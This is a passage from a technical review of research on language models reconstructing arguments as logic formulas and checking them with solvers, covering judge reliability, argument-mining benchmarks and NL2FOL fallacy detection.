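| GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, prompted | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| AAR | 100 | 21.4 |
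| GAAR, 60 types | 100 | 46.5 |
| GAAR, four types | 100 | – |

Ryu and colleagues conclude that GAAR beats both AAR and prompting on validity and faithfulness. On faithfulness, its lead over AAR is large, but its lead over the best prompted models is small enough that it could be due to chance. Even without ties, two equally faithful methods compared on the 241 test arguments could easily score anywhere from 44 to 56 by chance, and ties widen that range. GPT-5.2 scored 48.8, well inside the range, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, the same model that runs GAAR, scored 44.6, which is also inside it.

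The validity gap is much larger, but the comparison isn't quite even. The prompted models' finished reconstructions were translated using a separate prompt that didn't allow added premises, while the validity test in GAAR, as in AAR, uses a prompt with instructions to add whatever the proof is missing. The 100 percent validity rate also can't include formal fallacies, which GAAR leaves invalid on purpose.

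AAR has perfect validity but the lowest faithfulness in the table, below even much weaker models given a simple prompt. This shows that a loop can pass the solver's check every time while moving away from what people wrote. AAR's score of 4.5 out of 5 doesn't contradict this, because it came from human ratings of peer-review comments, the material AAR was built for.

GAAR is still an improvement for someone who needs formulas, because it makes reconstructions valid without an obvious loss of faithfulness. Someone who only wants to know what a columnist is arguing could probably prompt a strong model instead.

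### Who checks the judge?

The faithfulness scores depend on a model's judgement, so Ryu and colleagues had a human expert review 120 of the judge's decisions. The expert agreed with 89.2 percent. (The 99.0 percent accuracy for translations concerns only the step from prose to logic.)

That agreement is good enough to trust a result as lopsided as GAAR's against AAR. It isn't good enough to settle the close comparison with GPT-5.2, where an error rate of about 11 percent is far larger than the gap. None of the 120 decisions involved GPT-5.2's reconstructions. The expert also seems to have assessed the judge's decisions instead of choosing winners independently, which tends to produce more agreement.

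Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote GAAR's reconstructions, judged them inside the loop, and judged the final comparison, so if it misreads a certain kind of sentence, it may do so all three times. To address this, Ryu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, and GAAR still ranked above AAR and every prompted model.

However, they used a different measure for this. If only one of two reconstructions is valid, it wins automatically. The judge's view of faithfulness counts only when both are valid or neither is. Low scores for prompted models therefore partly reflect their invalid reconstructions.

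| Win rate against GAAR | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, prompted | 24.0 | 34.6 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, prompted | 33.3 | 40.8 | 33.7 |
| AAR | 21.4 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
| GAAR, 60 types | 46.5 | 51.1 | 50.0 |

The AAR row is the easiest to interpret because both engines always produce valid reconstructions, so only faithfulness can separate them. The outside judges still clearly preferred GAAR, but by a smaller margin. In all eight comparisons that Ryu and colleagues ran, including four not shown here, Claude was the judge most favourable to GAAR.

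This may be because GAAR revises each reconstruction until Claude accepts it, so Claude is later judging work it has already approved. Favouritism towards its own writing seems less likely. When Ryu and colleagues were choosing a model to run GAAR, Claude judged the candidates and rated the reconstructions by GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 above its own. (They still chose Claude because GPT-5.2 cost more than four times as much.)

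Ryu and colleagues accept that relying on one model may introduce biases. They suggest running GAAR with several models and keeping the best reconstruction, though they couldn't afford to do this themselves. It would catch some errors, but not those the models share. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese reasoning problems, went through translation by two models, several audits and expert review, and its documentation still warns that shared misreadings may remain.

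### Using a solver to compare translations

A solver can compare two formulas, as it does in CLOVER, but it can't compare a formula with a passage. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to check translations of Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates a rule into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again. If the solver finds that the two formulas aren't equivalent, at least one step changed the meaning, and a model looks for the faulty step and repairs it.

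As with CLOVER, a mistake that both formulas share goes unnoticed. For example, if the model drops the exception from the rule "Stop for a school bus unless an officer waves you on" when writing the first formula, the English version and the second formula will lack it too. An NLI program flagged about 16 percent of the rules that passed as differing noticeably in meaning from their English back-translations, and about twice that share of the rules that failed. The program was unreliable on legal text, so these figures are rough.

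The study also has some evidence on using a second model to diagnose faults. When GPT-5.2 both translated the traffic rules and diagnosed the faults, 124 of 150 rules passed, compared with 136 when Claude Opus 4.6 was the diagnoser. But Claude also did well at diagnosing its own translations, so the improvement may only show that Claude was better at diagnosis. GPT-5.2 nearly always attributed faults to the first step, mostly because it was prompted to examine that step first.

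A system can also check faithfulness without relying on a language model's judgment. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a large hand-written grammar of English to derive the possible meanings of a sentence and turns each one into a formula. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If the grammar can't cover the sentence or the search runs out of time, the system gives no verdict.

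Clark and Katz tested this check on 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of them with a single deliberate error. It got every pair right. The best language model judge accepted 98.8 percent of the correct formulas but caught only 49.9 percent of the wrong ones. A test based on translating back and forth caught 98.8 percent of the wrong formulas but accepted less than 1 percent of the correct ones. These results show that a check can fail badly either by accepting wrong formulas or by rejecting correct ones. All the models in these comparisons were small, so the figures don't show how a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would do.

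FOL-Proof has a much narrower task than GAAR's judge. It handles controlled English, one sentence at a time, and is far from able to interpret a columnist's sarcasm. It also needs some setup for each new type of material. When Clark and Katz allowed only problems in which every sentence had passed, they could answer just 25.5 percent of ProofWriter questions, though all of those answers were right. And since the system compares a formula with a sentence, it can't check an unstated premise.

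### More than one faithful reading

"Every student read a book" can mean that each student read a book, possibly a different one, or that there is one book they all read. The two meanings need different formulas, and either formula may be faithful to the text. Clark and Katz cite audits of translation datasets in which up to 48 percent of the sentences had more than one legitimate translation. A test that compares a model's formula with a single reference answer will therefore reject some good translations.

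FOL-Proof accepts any reading that the grammar allows, which is fairer but sometimes too permissive. For sentences like "Some museum is not open", it accepted a formula meaning that no museum is open, which the grammar permits but hardly any speaker would intend.

Whole arguments leave even more room for interpretation. One of GAAR's examples runs roughly like this: if there were no objective moral absolutes, we would expect cultures to disagree widely about punishment and war; they do disagree; so there are no moral absolutes. GAAR treats this as a formal fallacy, the same one as in the museum argument, and leaves it invalid. But the passage ends with the claim that a more flexible ethics "fits the evidence better", which sounds like an inference to the best explanation. On that reading, GAAR's own instructions would call for a connecting premise, and the solver would find the argument valid.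 This example has an intended answer because GPT-5.2 inserted the fallacy deliberately, but a newspaper column has no intended answer to check the system's version against.

Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that an argument may have several faithful reconstructions, which they raise as a problem for training a model on only one of them. This also affects their scores, because the judge can call a tie when two readings are equally good, but the win rates exclude ties. A win rate near 50 could therefore come from many close comparisons or from a few decided ones among many ties.

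The prompts also differ on how generous a faithful reading should be. The judge inside GAAR looks for the strongest sensible reading, while the judge in the final comparison is instructed not to reward a more charitable version and to penalize premises that fill a gap the author left. Both policies are useful. Someone rebutting a column should probably answer its best version, but a teacher marking an essay needs to see the gaps in the student's argument.

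## How often do models identify claims, conclusions and their links correctly?

The most direct evidence about NL2FOL's split comes from the 100 wrong verdicts that reviewers traced to their causes. Lalwani and colleagues drew them at random from the system's results with GPT-4o:

| Cause | Wrong verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 54 |
| Split into claims and implication | 19 |
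| Properties | 13 |
| Final formula | 13 |
| Incorrect label | 1 |

The split causes about a fifth of the failures, but that doesn't mean it goes wrong on a fifth of the arguments. With GPT-4o, NL2FOL gave the right verdict on 78 percent of its main test set. That leaves 22 wrong verdicts in every 100 inputs, and 19 percent of 22 is about 4. (It isn't clear which of two test sets the 100 mistakes came from. Accuracy on the other was 80 percent, which also gives about 4.)

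The true rate of bad splits is probably higher. Half of the test arguments are valid, and these are very easy to split because each joins two sentences, with the claim first and the implication after a word like "hence". The other half are fallacies. If all the harmful bad splits were among them, about 8 in 100 fallacies would have one.

The experts also examined only wrong verdicts, but a bad split can easily lead to a correct verdict. NL2FOL reports a fallacy whenever the solver finds a counterexample, and counterexamples are easier to find when a claim is missing. If the model had kept "I met a tall man" but dropped the claim about cheese, the solver would still have found a counterexample, and the verdict would have been counted as correct.

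### Passages with nothing to split

The low-carb diet example shows how a passage with only one statement can mislead NL2FOL. The model seems to have used "Everyone is doing the Low-Carb Diet" as both the claim and the implication, because the system ended up with this formula:

(∃b ∃a IsDoing(b, a)) ⇒ (∃c ∃a IsDoing(c, a))

The two sides differ only in having c in place of b, so no counterexample exists and the fallacy passed as valid.

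Leaving either the claim or the implication empty would have led to the right verdict, because both readings have a counterexample. If the sentence is an implication without a claim, the formula is just the right side, which is false in a situation where nobody does anything. If the sentence is a claim, and the listener has to supply "so you should do it too", the solver can find a situation where the diet is popular but not advisable.

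A prompt can let the model answer that a passage contains no argument. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for the main move in an argument and permits the answer NONE for passages that state a conclusion without arguing for it. The prompt includes the instruction that NONE is "a legitimate answer and you should expect to use it". NL2FOL's prompt has no equivalent option.

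More recent models also tend to find arguments where there are none. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on two argument datasets. In UKP, which covers eight controversial topics, the model has to decide whether a sentence argues for a position, argues against it, or isn't an argument. In Args.me every item is an argument, so the model only has to pick a side. GPT-5.2 did best on UKP, with 78.0 percent right, and got 91.9 percent right on Args.me. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing would get a third right on UKP and half right on Args.me.

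The most common mistake on UKP was to treat a neutral sentence as an argument. For example, one sentence said that the defects in American death-penalty laws had hardly changed since the early 1970s. Annotators labelled it as no argument, but a model classified it as opposing the death penalty. Neutral sentences misread as opposition made up 43.2 percent of the three best models' errors on the death-penalty topic. GPT-5.2 more often found arguments in neutral text than OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which are smaller and open-weight.

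Something similar happens with scientific writing. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models look for "claims" in 294 sentences from research papers. They use the word for any contestable assertion about a method, dataset or task, whether or not the writer uses it to support something else, so "assertion" is a safer term here. Human annotators found assertions in 113 of the sentences. Gemma 4, which flagged sentences most readily, found 96 percent of these, but 23 percent of the sentences it flagged contained no assertion. All three models tended to find more assertions per sentence than the annotators did.

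A majority vote among the three models reached an F1 of 0.864. Voting helped because the models rarely made the same mistake. Only 2 of the 113 assertions were missed by all three, and only 2 of the other 181 sentences were wrongly flagged by all three. Relying on one model would have been riskier. Qwen 3.6, the most cautious, found 76 percent of the assertions in results and later sections but only 42 percent of those in abstracts and conclusions, where authors usually put their main findings.

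Each extra claim gives the solver another premise, which rules out some possible counterexamples. If a model treats a passing remark as a claim, the solver may therefore classify an invalid argument as valid.

### Finding the conclusion

Pirozelli and colleagues tested their graph system on 42 short arguments from Sacrini's textbook, averaging 332 characters. An annotator compared the system's graphs with the book's diagrams, ignoring small differences in wording.

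| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Main conclusion | 92.5% correct |
| Components | precision 80.3, recall 72.9, F1 75.7 |
| Links between components | 80.6% correct |

The system did best at finding the main conclusion, though the sample is small. Its score of 92.5 percent isn't possible on 42 arguments but matches 37 out of 40, so two arguments may have been left out. With 40 arguments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 97 percent.

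The score for components understates how well the system did. The system often merged two sentences that the book's diagrams keep apart, which lowered recall because it returned too few components. Merging claims makes little difference to a formula that joins them with "and" anyway, but the system sometimes merged a premise with the conclusion, which is an error. Two other evaluators rated the graphs for completeness on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.96, so the system seems to have rarely left out anything important.

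The score for links has the opposite problem, because it excludes arguments where the graph and the diagram had fewer than two components in common. Those are the arguments that the system analysed worst.

These results are for short textbook arguments, written so that students can find the conclusion. Online comments are harder. Pietroń and colleagues found that models often went wrong on sentences with a contrast word such as "but" or "although", where the main point usually comes after the concession. In one example, the writer strongly supports the right to bear arms but wants something done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The larger gpt-oss model classified this as no argument. Pietroń and colleagues also list such sentences as a weakness of GPT-5.2, which they say may miss the main conclusion.

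Researchers counted about 6,900 errors in sentences with contrasts and about 1,300 in sentences with words like "because" and "therefore". Contrasts may be harder, or they may just be more common in the data. The 1,300 errors show that an explicit "because" doesn't guarantee a correct reading.

Some systems identify the conclusion first. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) describes a chain of prompts that starts this way and reports that it gave good results. This order makes sense if the conclusion is the easiest part to get right, although a mistake there will affect every later step.

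### Where a claim starts and stops

Pirozelli and colleagues also ran a simplified version of their system on two standard collections, one of persuasive essays by students and one of abstracts of medical trials. They compared it with a system that Gaku Morio and colleagues trained for this kind of task in 2022. All scores in the table are F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task | Essays, prompted | Essays, trained | Abstracts, prompted | Abstracts, trained |
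|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding components | 33.0 | 85.2 | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| Finding links | 0.4 | 55.7 | 20.8 | 39.7 |
| Finding links, correct components supplied | 22.9 | – | 51.5 | – |

The prompted system's very low score on essays may understate its ability, because a component counts as found only if it matches the annotators' version exactly. If the annotators marked "the museum closes on Mondays" and the model returned "Since the museum closes on Mondays", the model would get no credit for that claim or for any link to or from it. The trained system could learn from examples exactly where annotators start and end a component, but the prompted system had no instructions about this.

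To measure the effect, Pirozelli and colleagues matched each predicted component with its closest counterpart and counted it as correct if enough of the characters overlapped. With a threshold of 60 percent, F1 rose to about 82 on essays and 68 on abstracts. On essays, then, most of the gap seems to come from boundaries, although a looser count would raise the trained system's score as well. On abstracts, the looser count helps much less, so there the system and the annotators more often disagree about what belongs in the argument. (The same analysis has the essay score falling almost to zero when the match must be perfect. That is hard to square with 33.0 in the table, so the two calculations probably differ in some way.)

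Exact boundaries are a problem for other models too. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tasks from 33 earlier datasets. One task is to divide web texts into argumentative and non-argumentative parts, again scored by exact matching. GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 without training on this task. The best of the open-weight models trained on it reached only 0.270, so even training doesn't always teach a model to find the boundaries.

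Low scores on tasks like this are weak evidence of whether a model can prepare an argument for a solver. If a model finds the right claim but marks its start or end in the wrong place, its output is still good enough for the next stage. Including the word "since" at the start of a claim, for example, doesn't change its formula, and NL2FOL rewrites the claims anyway.

Pirozelli and colleagues generated only one set of graphs with each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so their scores don't reflect how much the graphs vary between runs. It also isn't clear which of these models produced the published scores.

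Models are more consistent on single decisions than on whole graphs. Pietroń and colleagues gave most of their models the same prompt three times, and the larger ones usually repeated their answers. But if a graph takes eight independent decisions and a model repeats each one 95 percent of the time, the whole graph will come out the same only about 66 percent of the time.

### Linking claims to conclusions

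The prompted system scored 51.5 for links in medical abstracts when it was given the correct components, while the trained system scored 39.7. Pirozelli and colleagues present this as an improvement on the best earlier result. However, the trained system apparently had to find its own components, which would have put it at a disadvantage because a link can't count as correct if either end is wrong.

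They also conclude that finding components is the main bottleneck. This fits the results on abstracts but not on essays, where the prompted system scored only 22.9 even when it was given every component. Essays are longer, so they have more possible links to choose from.

Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, made the task easier by considering only pairs of components in the same paragraph. They took 2,407 pairs from the same collection of student essays and had models decide whether the first component supported the second, attacked it, or did neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the three labels, was 0.578.

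Baba and Chudziak's method scored slightly higher, at 0.585. A model first estimates how likely each label is. If the highest estimate is below about 70 percent, two copies of a model argue for the two most likely labels and another model acts as judge. The models debated 14 percent of the pairs this way. When they debated every pair, the score fell to 0.561. Baba and Chudziak chose the 70 percent threshold by comparing results on the same test pairs, so a gain of 0.007 could easily be due to chance.

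Attacks were the hardest to identify, with an F1 of 0.427 even for the best version, against 0.630 for support. The test set contains only 42 attacks, so that score is unreliable. For a split like NL2FOL's, failing to recognize attacks matters mainly when the speaker discusses an objection, because the model may list the objection as a claim.

The results for parliamentary debates are better. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, had models label 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament, again as support, attack or neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 74 percent right without any solved examples in its prompt. They also tried three other models with and without examples:

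| Model | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 65% | 55% |
| Qwen3 30B | 64% | 45% |

Solved examples made two of the three models much worse here, although they are meant to help. One example showed support and the other an attack, but neither showed an unrelated pair, so the models may have learned to expect a relation every time.

The examples in ArgBench were more varied. Ajjour and colleagues put four randomly chosen examples in each prompt, enough for about one per label on average. With these examples, GPT-4.1's mean score on the 16 argument-mining tasks rose from 0.536 to 0.597, and Qwen3 32B's from 0.415 to 0.501. Some of the other models did slightly worse with examples. Anyone writing a few-shot prompt for splitting arguments should probably include a passage with no argument, and test whether the examples help at all.

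### How far people agree

All these scores depend on human labels, and people often disagree about arguments. In the parliamentary study, two coders labelled each pair and agreed on 76.6 percent of them, and a third settled the rest. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this level of agreement may limit how well any model can do.

Claude's 74 percent measures agreement with the settled labels, while the 76.6 percent measures agreement between the two coders, so the closeness of the figures doesn't show that Claude is nearly as good as a person. When the two coders agreed, both matched the settled label. When they disagreed and the third coder sided with one of them, only that one matched. On average, a coder therefore matched the settled label about 76.6 + 23.4/2 = 88.3 percent of the time. This overstates the coders' accuracy, since they helped create the labels, but the human level is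 probably higher than 76.6 percent.

Verma and colleagues made a fairer comparison on 60 sentences that several people had labelled. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each annotator's agreement with the other two ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.89. The three-model vote scored 0.82 against the human majority, about the same as the lowest annotator score.

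Annotators agreed much less about what an assertion contained. They picked out its subject and object and chose a relation between them from a fixed list, such as "outperforms". Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.65 for subjects and objects but only 0.46 for relations. For a sentence in which a certain kind of information "complements well" another, one annotator chose "other", a second chose "is suited for", and a third chose "is comparable to", so no model could agree with all three.

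Some apparent errors by models are problems with the labels. Pietroń and colleagues had an annotator recheck 442 sentences about abortion where GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original label. The annotator considered 205 of them borderline. After relabelling, GPT-5.2 was right in 87 cases and still wrong in 355, about four out of five. Counting those 87 as correct would raise its accuracy on all 2,000 sentences in the set from about 78 to 82 percent. The 82 percent figure is probably a little too high, because the annotator didn't recheck sentences where the model and the original label agreed, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

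Definitions can matter even more than disagreements between annotators. Verma and colleagues used the three-model vote to train a smaller model, then tested it on a dataset that other researchers had built using a different definition of a claim. It flagged only 54 percent of the sentences marked there as evidence for a paper's main claims. But when a person reviewed 50 of the sentences it missed, only 6 percent counted as claims under the definition it had learned. Most of the others described a procedure or announced a contribution ("we propose ..."). *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) uses yet another definition in its test on grant abstracts, under which a claim must be empirically testable.

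A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for human labels. *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts* (2026) uses a language model to extract arguments from cybersecurity standards, along with a confidence level that is also model-generated. The paper acknowledges that the accuracy of the extraction is unknown without a comparison with human annotations. Pietroń and colleagues tested confidence by combining a model's answers to four versions of a prompt. On UKP, a simple majority vote raised accuracy by 4.4 points on average, while weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised it by only 2.4.

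When a short argument states its conclusion explicitly, a model's choice of conclusion is reliable enough to use, and a reader can check it in seconds. The list of claims needs a closer check against the passage, because a claim may be missing or a passing remark may have become a premise, but exactly where each claim starts and ends can usually be ignored. Models are less reliable at deciding whether a passage contains an argument, and at working out how the statements in a long text support or attack each other.

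Newer models have since replaced the closed models that these tests used, including GPT-5.2, and may well miss fewer contrasts and objections. But better models won't settle the borderline cases. If two careful readers disagree about whether a sentence is a premise, there may be no single correct split, and it would be more useful to give the solver both versions and see whether the verdict changes.

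## Does splitting an argument first judge it better than asking a model directly?

A model can also judge directly whether a passage's reasoning is fallacious, without splitting the argument, translating it into a formula or using a solver. Lalwani and colleagues compared NL2FOL with direct prompting on two collections of fallacies. With GPT-4o, direct prompting did much better on textbook examples, while NL2FOL did better on sentences from climate news.

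### The main experiment

Jin, Lalwani and colleagues (2022) assembled both collections in *Logical Fallacy Detection* and sorted the fallacies into 13 types. LOGIC's quiz questions are short and contain mistakes that a student should be able to spot. For LOGICCLIMATE, annotators read news articles about climate change and marked the fallacies they found. Each of its 1,079 samples is only the sentence that contains the marked words.

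The valid arguments are entailment pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of more than 570,000 sentence pairs that people labelled for NLI. Each test had equal numbers of fallacies and valid arguments. The solved examples in the prompts all came from LOGIC, so the results on LOGICCLIMATE show how the methods handle unfamiliar material.

In the table, "flagged" is the share of fallacies a method caught, and "accepted" is the share of valid arguments it passed (again worked out from accuracy and recall). Accuracy is the average of the two.

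| Model and method | LOGIC: flagged | LOGIC: accepted | LOGIC: F1 | Climate: flagged | Climate: accepted | Climate: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, direct | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 7B, NL2FOL | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, NL2FOL | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
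| GPT-4o, direct | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, NL2FOL | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| o1-preview, direct | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The paper highlights a 22-point lead on LOGICCLIMATE, which is the gap between NL2FOL and a direct prompt when both use GPT-4o. NL2FOL leads the best direct result on that set, from o1-preview, by 13 points.

F1 also makes the direct results look worse than they are, because it gives no credit for accepting a valid argument. A program that calls everything a fallacy scores 0.67, which equals o1-preview's score and beats GPT-4o's. Yet that program gets only half the items right, while o1-preview got 73 percent right and GPT-4o got 70 percent. On accuracy, NL2FOL with GPT-4o still leads GPT-4o alone by 10 points and o1-preview by 7, but on LOGIC the direct prompt is ahead by 18.

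### Why climate news reversed the result

Lalwani and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have seen LOGIC and its labels in training, because the items come from public websites. If so, the direct scores on LOGIC partly reflect memorization, and LOGICCLIMATE is the fairer test.

This is plausible, since a popular quiz question may appear online many times with its answer. But Jin and colleagues released both collections together, so exposure to the published files would have helped on both. There is also some evidence against simple memorization. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, gave GPT-4o the names of LOGIC's 13 types and had it pick one for each item. It was right 62.7 percent of the time, which is low for a model that remembers the labels. (It isn't decisive, because LOGIC groups several fallacies under one name. A model that remembered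 the quiz answer "no true Scotsman" would still have to know that LOGIC files it under "intentional fallacy".)

The table suggests another explanation. When prompted directly, GPT-4o accepted nearly all the valid arguments in both tests, so its whole decline comes from flagging only 42 percent of the climate fallacies, compared with 96 percent of the textbook ones. Some of those climate sentences don't look like fallacies. *ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints one that says only that someone called Barrie now works for the Climate Change Institute at a university in Canberra. LOGICCLIMATE labels it an intentional fallacy, but 14 of the 15 models tested in the paper answered that it contained no fallacy, which seems the right answer for anyone who can't see the rest of the article. Another sentence reports that US emissions of several pollutants fell by almost 70 percent. Its official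 label is ad hominem, an attack on a person, but all 15 models called it a faulty generalization.

A direct prompt loses a point when it answers "no fallacy" for the sentence about Barrie. NL2FOL has no such answer. Unless its claim and implication match, the solver will probably find a counterexample, and the system then reports a fallacy and gets the point. Without its background rules, NL2FOL flagged 94 percent of the climate fallacies but accepted only about 20 percent of the valid arguments, so a system can score high on flagging fallacies without being good at telling them from valid arguments. With the rules it reached 80 percent on both, which is considerably better, but some of its correct verdicts may still result only from a mismatch between claim and implication.

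Other results cast doubt on the labels. Jin and colleagues trained a model called Electra on LOGIC to name fallacy types. Its F1 was 53 percent on LOGIC and 23 percent on LOGICCLIMATE, and further training on LOGICCLIMATE raised the climate score by only one point. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025) examined 503 mistakes by GPT-4o-mini on 29 climate datasets, including LOGICCLIMATE. They judged 16.6 percent to be clear label errors and another 38.8 percent to be ambiguous cases. Those figures cover all 29 datasets. For LOGICCLIMATE alone, Huang and colleagues cite Calamai and colleagues for the finding that 40 percent of errors come from isolating an argument from its context.

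The wording of the direct prompt also matters a lot. Huang and colleagues had models name up to three fallacies for each of 107 LOGICCLIMATE sentences. Going by their error counts, GPT-4o seems to have answered "no fallacy" for only about six, so it found fallacies in about 94 percent of the sentences with this prompt, compared with 42 percent with another. A prompt that implies there are fallacies would presumably also lead the model to find more of them in valid arguments, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o could have beaten the pipeline. But the 0.58 score comes from a single prompt, so it is a poor estimate of what direct prompting can do.

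### Two sources, two styles

In both tests, the valid arguments all come from SNLI and the fallacies all come from another source. The SNLI arguments describe everyday scenes, such as two dogs fighting in a field, while the fallacies are about vaccines, politicians, teachers or carbon emissions. A model could score well by labelling every scene valid and every opinion a fallacy, without assessing the reasoning.

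Calamai and colleagues tested a simple classifier that relies on such cues alone, by counting words. Across their 29 datasets, it had an average F1 of 69.2 percent, against 69.8 for GPT-4o-mini. The NL2FOL comparison doesn't include such a classifier, so it doesn't show how much of the task word counts alone would solve.

GPT-4o can't have relied very heavily on the difference, at least on LOGICCLIMATE. It missed more than half of the climate fallacies, even though sentences about dogs in fields are even easier to tell apart from climate news than from quiz questions. The difference may have helped more on LOGIC, because the prompt's solved examples came from the same source as the fallacies.

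SNLI's neutral pairs could remove the problem, because they have the same style as its entailments but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A typical bad argument made this way would be "A woman sits on a park bench, hence she is waiting for a friend." A test could also take both its good and bad arguments from real discussions. Papadopulos and colleagues used one such dataset of Reddit comments, some of which contain no fallacy, and OpenAI's o4-mini classified 82.8 percent correctly with only a list of fallacy names to guide it.

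Many of the arguments labelled "valid" aren't logically valid, because their premises can be true while their conclusions are false. For example, one argument concludes that dogs are outside because they are fighting in a field, but nothing in it rules out an indoor field. NL2FOL found this counterexample, and its verdict on the formula was correct, but it was marked wrong because people had labelled these pairs by what a reader would ordinarily conclude.

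The rules about background knowledge affect the scores so much because they come from an NLI check on pairs of properties. SNLI is a collection of NLI problems, so the system has to solve part of the labelling task before the solver starts. A control could run the NLI check on the whole claim and the whole implication, with no formal logic afterward. If that scored as well, the split would be useful, but the predicates, quantifiers and solver would add little to the accuracy.

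### The solver and GPT-4o as judges of the same formulas

Lalwani and colleagues ran one comparison that isolates the solver stage. They kept NL2FOL's formulas but used GPT-4o instead of the solver to judge whether each formula was valid.

| Test set | Judge of the formula | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC and SNLI | Solver | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| LOGIC and SNLI | GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
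| LOGICCLIMATE and SNLI | Solver | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LOGICCLIMATE and SNLI | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The solver does better than GPT-4o on every measure, as expected, because it computes exactly what GPT-4o had to judge. Accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's labels, so the 20 percent of cases where the solver disagrees with them come from errors in the earlier stages or in the labels.

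On LOGIC, GPT-4o judged 96 percent of arguments correctly from the original passage but only 69 percent from the formula. The translation evidently removed a lot that GPT-4o had been using, whether reasoning, style or a memory of the quiz. Using the solver on the formulas raised accuracy to 78 percent, recovering 9 of the 27 points lost. On LOGICCLIMATE, accuracy rose from 70 percent with the passage to 73 with the formula and 80 with the solver. So the solver accounted for most of the pipeline's advantage on climate news.

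GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. They would probably make few mistakes on formulas this short, which would shrink the gap between the two judges. The solver would still be worth keeping because it takes little compute and gives the same answer every time.

This experiment compares one prompt with the whole pipeline. It doesn't test a version in which GPT-4o is given the claim and the implication in plain English and judges those, so we can't tell from the results whether splitting alone helps.

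### Invalid is not the same as fallacious

NL2FOL treats "invalid" and "fallacious" as the same property, but they differ in both directions.

| Argument | Simplified formula | Solver's verdict | Good argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is the best because she is better than anyone else. | B ⇒ B | Valid | No, it is circular |
| It has snowed in Calgary every winter so far, so it will snow this winter. | (S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) ⇒ Sₙ₊₁ | Counterexample | Yes |
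| The new maths teacher is fat, so she doesn't know anything. | F ⇒ ¬K | Counterexample | No, her weight is irrelevant |
| The new maths teacher has a maths degree, so she knows some maths. | D ⇒ K | Counterexample | Yes |

The circular argument comes from Jin and colleagues. A translation might use separate predicates for "best" and "better than anyone else", and then the solver would find a counterexample. But a good background step would connect the two predicates, and the argument would pass again. Improving that step should therefore make the system *worse* at catching circular arguments, which make up 7 percent of LOGIC. (They are only 0.5 percent of LOGICCLIMATE, so this limitation hardly affects the climate result.)

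Direct prompting has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. When Papadopulos and colleagues had models match each argument to the closest pattern in a list of fallacies, the models identified circular reasoning more accurately than any other type.

The two arguments about the teacher have the same form. Both go from one property to another, and both have a counterexample. A fat teacher may know things, and a graduate may have forgotten everything. The insult is a bad argument because weight is irrelevant to knowledge, while a degree is some evidence of it. A solver can't detect that difference, because F and D are only letters in a formula. NL2FOL would correctly label the insult a fallacy, but only because it has a counterexample, which is also true of the sensible argument.

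Other fallacies depend on a false premise or a shift of meaning. "You're either for the war or against the troops" implies the argument (W ∨ A) ∧ ¬W ⇒ A, which is valid. But someone can oppose the war and support the troops, so the either-or premise is false. LOGIC also labels this argument about abortion as equivocation: killing innocent human beings is immoral, fetuses are innocent human beings, so killing them is immoral. If "human being" has one meaning throughout, the argument is valid. The label is correct only if the meaning shifts, and people on opposite sides of the debate would disagree about whether it does.

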